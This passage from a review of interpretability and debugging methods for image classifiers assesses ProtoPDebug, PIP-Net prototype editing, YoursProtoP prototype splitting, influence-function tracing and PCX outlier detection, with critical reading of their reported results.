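The final version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* reports that the average F1 score on test photographs rose from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 combines the share of a network's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Scores rose for all five species, but two species gained 0.26 each, about four fifths of the total gain. In an earlier version of the paper, one of those two gained only 0.02 and the average reached 0.62. The size of the benefit therefore seems to depend on the details of the experiment.

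This test comes closer to finding an unknown fault, since nobody told the participants to look for branches or sky. But they knew from the question "bird or background?" what kind of fault to look for, and the researchers had picked species with that fault. Their answers would not have revealed that a network relied on the wrong part of the bird.

The third test used chest X-rays of people with and without COVID-19. Earlier research had shown that networks trained on these images relied on text in them and other traces of how hospitals produced them. The test X-rays came from different collections than the training X-rays, so features specific to the training collections were less likely to help. Members of the research team gave the feedback themselves, and F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over several rounds.

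That is a large improvement on new data, but the corrected network still performed poorly. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images, so a classifier that always answered "COVID-19" would score 0.51 if the score refers to the positive class. The researchers also changed other training settings between rounds, so the feedback may not account for the whole improvement.

### Switching prototypes off or splitting them

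*Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023) applied PIP-Net to images of bone fractures and skin cancer. The prototypes made it easy to spot labeling errors and unwanted text in X-rays. People could then correct the network by switching off the prototypes they didn't want, rather than retraining it.

Switching off a prototype is quick, and its effect is easy to predict. Because PIP-Net uses no negative weights, removing a prototype can only lower a class's score or leave it unchanged. However, the network learns nothing to replace the missing prototype. If it relied on the text because it had no good prototype for the fracture, switching off the text prototype could make it miss more fractures.

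A prototype can also mix a useful feature with an unwanted one. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, a system that lets people split such prototypes. It starts with a PIP-Net and shows a person the patches that best match a prototype. The person assigns each patch to concept A, concept B or neither.

The system then copies the prototype's channel and trains the original to respond to A and the copy to respond to B. PIP-Net's softmax helps separate them, because one channel's value can rise only if the total of the others falls. The rest of the network stays fixed during this step, and the system then briefly retrains the last-layer weights for the two channels.

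In the user study, 54 people each examined the ten prototypes that a computer had rated as most mixed, for birds, cars or pets:

| Images | Prototypes that people judged to be mixed | Splits that people judged to be an improvement | Agreement between people on the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 92% | 88% | 89% |
| Cars | 86% | 84% | 87% |
| Pets | 71% | 80% | 50% |

The task took 6 to 10 minutes on average. The low agreement for pets may mean some of those prototypes mixed more than two concepts. The ratings may also be inflated, since people were judging splits they had made themselves.

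The result for birds is more objective, but the computer chose the splits automatically. The prototypes matched body parts more consistently, with purity rising from 0.84 to 0.90, while accuracy stayed at 84.3 percent. On artificial bird images, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

ProtoPDebug and YoursProtoP have different purposes. With YoursProtoP, Michalski and colleagues made prototypes easier to understand but did not test whether people could find or remove a spurious feature. Splitting prototypes could still help with that. For example, if one prototype matches both a bird's head and the branch behind it, a person could split it and then forbid only the branch.

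### Tracing one wrong prediction

Sometimes a user wants to know what caused a single error. Koh and Liang studied a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. The original data had 24 children under 10, of whom 3 had returned. The researchers removed 20 who had not, so 3 of the remaining 4 had returned. As a result, the model made mistakes on many of the children in the test data.

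The model was simple enough that its weights could be inspected directly, but this didn't help because 14 of its 127 input features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. Ranking the training patients by their influence on the prediction for a misclassified child made the four remaining children stand out, each with 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next patient. The three who had returned to hospital pushed the model towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it.

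This is a good demonstration because the training examples revealed something that the weights did not. But the researchers had created the fault and knew that the four patients had age in common. A doctor looking at the same four records would have to work that out from 127 features. The obvious correction would be to add more children to the training data, but the study did not test whether this improved predictions.

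Yeh and colleagues described a more natural case, in which nobody had planted the labels. They linked misclassified antelopes to four training photographs that showed antelopes but whose labels left them out. They suggested removing such photographs or allowing more than one label per picture, but did not retrain the network to see whether either change would reduce the errors.

Some training examples that cause faults look normal. In another experiment, Koh and Liang made changes to training photographs of dogs and fish that were too small to see, then retrained the network's last layer. They separately targeted each of the 591 test photographs that the network had originally classified correctly. Altering one of the 1,800 training photographs changed the answer for 57 percent of these test photographs, and altering ten changed it for all but one.

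An influence ranking might point to the altered photograph, but a person looking at it would see an ordinary dog. The change was much larger in the network's representation, so a computer might detect it there.

### Deciding whether to trust a prediction

A user who can't correct a network may still want to know when to reject its answer. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen, 2021) compared ways to help people decide this. According to Adebayo and colleagues, heat maps were no more effective than the nearest training examples. On a difficult dog-breed task, people who saw heat maps did worse than the classifier did alone.

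Nearest examples are therefore a reasonable alternative to heat maps for this purpose, since they give a person something familiar to compare. If a network labels a dog as a husky and the nearest training photographs show dogs with different ears, the person has a reason to doubt the label. But someone can reject a wrong answer without learning what caused it, so the result doesn't show that nearest examples help people correct a network.

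*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) automates part of this check with a method called PCX. PCX measures how much each concept in a hidden layer contributes to a prediction, then groups the predictions for a class by their pattern of contributions. It uses a typical training example from each group as a prototype. A new prediction counts as unusual if its pattern is far from all the groups.

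Suppose the dumbbell classifier, whose score is 3a + b, gives most photographs of dumbbells about 6 points for metal and 1 for arm. A photograph with no metal and 7 parts arm also scores 7, so its logit looks normal. PCX would flag it because its contributions of 0 and 7 are far from the usual 6 and 1. PCX has an advantage here over methods that test a named concept, because nobody has to suspect arms beforehand.

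PCX's weakness is that it flags unusual predictions, whether or not they are wrong. If most training photographs showed an arm holding the dumbbell, a large contribution from the arm would be normal. PCX would then flag a correctly classified dumbbell on the floor and accept a bare arm misclassified as a dumbbell. The arm might still be visible in the class's prototypes, but a person would have to look at them and recognize it as a fault.
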